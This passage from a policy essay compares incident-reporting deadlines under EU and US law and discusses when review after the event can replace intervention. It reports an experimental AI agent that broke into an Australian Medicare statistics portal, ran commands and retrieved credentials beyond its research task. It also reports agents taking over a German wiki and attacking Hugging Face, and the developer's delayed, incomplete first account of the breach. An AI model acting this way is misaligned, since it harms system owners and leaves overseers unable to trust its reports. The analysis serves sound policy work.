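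Suppose a content delivery network sends out a faulty attack filter at 09:00 on Monday 1 February. The filter cuts a trading firm off from its clients. Both companies notice at once, the trading firm classifies the incident as major at 13:00, and service returns at 15:00. If each company reports at the last permitted moment, the reports arrive as follows:

| Report | Trading firm (DORA) | Content delivery network (NIS 2) |
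|---|---|---|
| First | Monday, 17:00 | Tuesday, 09:00 |
| Second | Thursday, 17:00 | Thursday, 09:00 |
| Final | 4 March | 4 March |

The outage ends two hours before the first report, so neither law would help anyone intervene. The company that caused the outage reports 16 hours later than the affected company. Until Tuesday, regulators who want to warn the network's other customers would have to rely on the affected company's account.

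Under DORA, a firm that takes longer to classify an incident as major can get a later deadline for its first notification. If the trading firm doesn't classify the incident as major until Wednesday at 09:00, its first notification is due at 13:00 that day. Weekends can also extend the deadlines, but banks, exchanges and other essential firms cannot use this extension for the first two reports.

The first DORA notification only has to include basic facts, such as when and how the firm detected the incident, because staff are still dealing with it. The final report must give the root causes, the costs and any earlier incidents of the same kind. It does not specifically have to include the program's version or the text of a faulty rule.

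Under NIS 2, national authorities can gather evidence by inspecting an essential operator's premises, ordering an audit after a significant incident, and demanding data and documents (EUR-Lex, 2022). They should reply to an early warning within 24 hours where possible, and can require the operator to inform the public.

The Commission has proposed a single EU portal for reports under both laws, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, an analysis by the law firm Kennedys, notes that the NIS 2 deadlines would stay the same. The portal would therefore reduce paperwork without making warnings arrive earlier.

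### American rules and the Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has separate incident-reporting rules for different industries. Exchanges and clearing houses must notify the SEC of a serious system failure immediately and follow up in writing within 24 hours. The rule does not cover ordinary brokers, so it would not apply to a repeat of Knight's failure. The SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers in 2023 and withdrew the proposal in 2025. Banks have 36 hours to tell their regulators about a serious incident. Listed companies must publicly disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors.

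A 2022 law sets a general duty for critical infrastructure operators to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, but the duty starts only when the government's final rule takes effect. The responsible agency missed the October 2025 deadline for that rule and moved its target to May 2026.

The US government created the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to review cyber incidents, loosely modelling it on the agency that investigates plane crashes. Its members were officials and industry experts. In 2024 the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion in which hackers linked to China read American officials' emails. It also found that Microsoft had published an inaccurate account of the likely cause, admitted this to the board in November 2023, and did not correct the public version until the following March. Microsoft might not have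 corrected it without questions from an outside reviewer.

The board had no power to compel evidence, and some members worked for companies that competed with those under review. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members while they were investigating a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies, before they had published any findings on it.

### The Medicare portal

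OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 is an example of late notice after an intrusion by an AI agent. OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model, without the full safeguards of its public products, on research questions about published statistics. One question concerned government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the agency Services Australia.

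The dates below come mainly from documents tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises.

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. | 83 |
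| 11 September | Staff see the email at 2:12 p.m. | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 22 September | OpenAI briefs officials | 95 |
| 24 September | The prime minister makes the breach public | 97 |

OpenAI attributed the delay after August to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking is reasonable after a search through billions of runs, but a first notice can be short and provisional, as it is under DORA. OpenAI knew of a working way into a government server for at least 29 days before it told the owner, and another intruder could have found it in that time.

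The email was easy to miss. OpenAI sent it to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, describing a "security vulnerability". It read much like a routine report under the company's existing procedure for flaws in other people's software, set out in OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025). But OpenAI's agent had used the flaw to run commands and read files, so the company should have phoned the agency's security staff. Services Australia shares the blame for the next delay. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it also received hoaxes.

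The first account was also incomplete. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (passwords or keys). OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published 18 days later, apologised for the breach and the response. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes that statement as listing credentials among the things the model retrieved. According to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI's briefing. The developer held the records that explained the agent's behaviour, so the victim could not complete a review alone.

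A deadline of 24 hours from when OpenAI became aware of the breach would have brought the notice forward by about four weeks. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, when the company had not yet found the breach. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say OpenAI was also late to notice the attack on Hugging Face, doing so only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat. Developers would need a duty to monitor their agents' outside connections as well as a duty to report.

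NIS 2 would be a poor model for this duty because it makes operators report incidents that affect their own services. Under a similar law, Services Australia, which did not know about the breach, would have had to report it. The harm also might not have counted as significant, because the agent took aggregate statistics but no patient records.

Outsiders can sometimes discover an incident without the developer's help. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki and rebuilt deleted pages from its edit history. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and Nolan (2026) writes that some employees had known for weeks. The researchers could recover the pages because the wiki kept a public history of every edit, which a private server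 would not have done.

Australia's government has accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare case. One asks it to consider making developers' and agencies' reporting of AI safety incidents compulsory within a set time, including incidents of misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions). This does not yet create a duty to report (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). The government plans a new regulator (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026) and legislation next year. It has not published the review's findings (Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026), so other agencies and developers cannot learn from them.

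### When review can replace intervention

A company can reasonably rely on review after the event, without a person able to step in, if the harm from any one failure is bounded, failures recur in recognisable forms, reviewers can reconstruct the causes, and someone is required to act on their findings.

Limits on harm must be in place before a system fails. If a trading program has a $10 million exposure limit, the firm can survive a failure and correct the program. Knight had no such limit, so what it learned came too late to help it. Lost money can at least be replaced, but actions that could cause irreversible harm, such as leaking medical records, must be blocked in advance because a review cannot undo them. In the Medicare case, the harm stayed small because the server held only statistics, not because OpenAI had restricted what the agent could reach.

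People learn little from a failure they never see. If a failure has a 1% chance of happening at a firm each year, one firm would wait a century, on average, for its first case, but 200 similar firms would see about two cases a year between them. Firms that share reports can therefore become familiar with failures that are rare at any one firm.

That works only if the firms fail separately. A market-wide crash hits all 200 at once and gives the industry only one case to study. The next crash may also take a different form, as the crypto crash of 2025 did.

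Near misses can warn of larger failures. Knight had an accident with weekend test data ten months before its disaster, and Citigroup had a smaller incident in 2020 on the same desk as its later, larger one. NIS 2 lets companies report near misses voluntarily and protects them from extra obligations for doing so. Australia's review recommends exploring similar protections for AI developers. Near misses take little effort to investigate, but staff have to recognise them. OpenAI's on-call team, for example, saw no need to stop the hacking test that set off an alert in June.

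Failures that involve many organisations are the hardest to reconstruct. Economists had the full record of E-mini orders from the flash crash and still could not be sure why prices recovered. A fault at CenturyLink spread through thousands of other networks, whose operators each saw only part of what happened. A full log of an AI agent's actions may still leave the cause of a failure unclear, because it records what the agent did but does not reliably show why.

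When one company is at fault, it has a clear duty to act. But if ten market makers withdraw from a falling market, each firm's review would correctly find that its program worked as intended, leaving no firm with anything to correct. Only a regulator or an exchange can act on these findings.

By these tests, review afterwards is enough for most mistaken blocks by an attack filter, provided customers can report them and the filter's rules are limited in reach. A rule that can disable every router at once, or an agent with access to patient records, needs limits or approval beforehand, however good the later investigation would be.

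### Whether reviews prevent repeat failures

In 2013, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples of people who had discussed their performance after a task, and found that they did about 25% better than comparison groups. Most of these discussions were short and took place soon after a training exercise, so the result does not show that a long report by a regulator prevents later outages.

The failures in markets and networks suggest that companies repair the specific fault more reliably than the wider weakness behind it. Cloudflare stopped using Flowspec, but another DDoS rule later caused errors across its network, and Knight did not apply the lesson of its test-data accident to its other systems. These few cases were chosen because something went wrong again, and failures that a review prevented leave no record.

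There are better figures on Services Australia, the agency that received OpenAI's late notice, though they concern its own reporting. The agency has a legal deadline for reporting serious data breaches to the privacy regulator, but an audit found that it reported 117 of 165 (71%) over seven years at least 50 days after becoming aware of them. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* adds that an internal audit had identified delays in September 2023. The agency marked the resulting recommendations as closed the next month, but the national auditor had not verified that it had carried them out. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports that the agency processed only 27% of confirmed breaches on time between 2019 and 2025, with some improvement afterwards. A regulator could make such reviews more effective by testing each repair before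 letting anyone close the recommendation.

### What fines can do

Fines often come late and may be small compared with the sums at stake. Knight's penalty was less than 3% of its losses. Citigroup's was larger than the trading loss but came two years after the mistaken sale. In 2022, after large thefts of customer data, Australia's attorney-general announced that the fine for failing to protect it would rise from A$2.2 million to A$50 million so that companies would not treat it as "the cost of doing business", The News reported. The AI researcher Toby Walsh now argues that AI companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough", and he wants their leaders to face criminal liability.

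Suppose a safeguard costs £3 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a serious incident from 3% to 1%. If the fine for an incident is £50 million, the safeguard saves the company an average of £1 million a year in fines. The fine would have to exceed £150 million to justify the safeguard by itself. A trading firm also stands to lose its own money, which may be reason enough to buy the safeguard. An AI developer whose agent breaks into somebody else's server may lose very little, so the fine matters more.

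Large fines can also discourage reporting. If an incident carries a £50 million fine and regulators have a 40% chance of discovering it unaided, a company that stays silent expects to pay £20 million, while one that reports pays the full £50 million. If a prompt report reduces the fine to £10 million, reporting becomes cheaper than staying silent. Australia appears to favour this approach. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, but the government has not yet said how long they will have to report.
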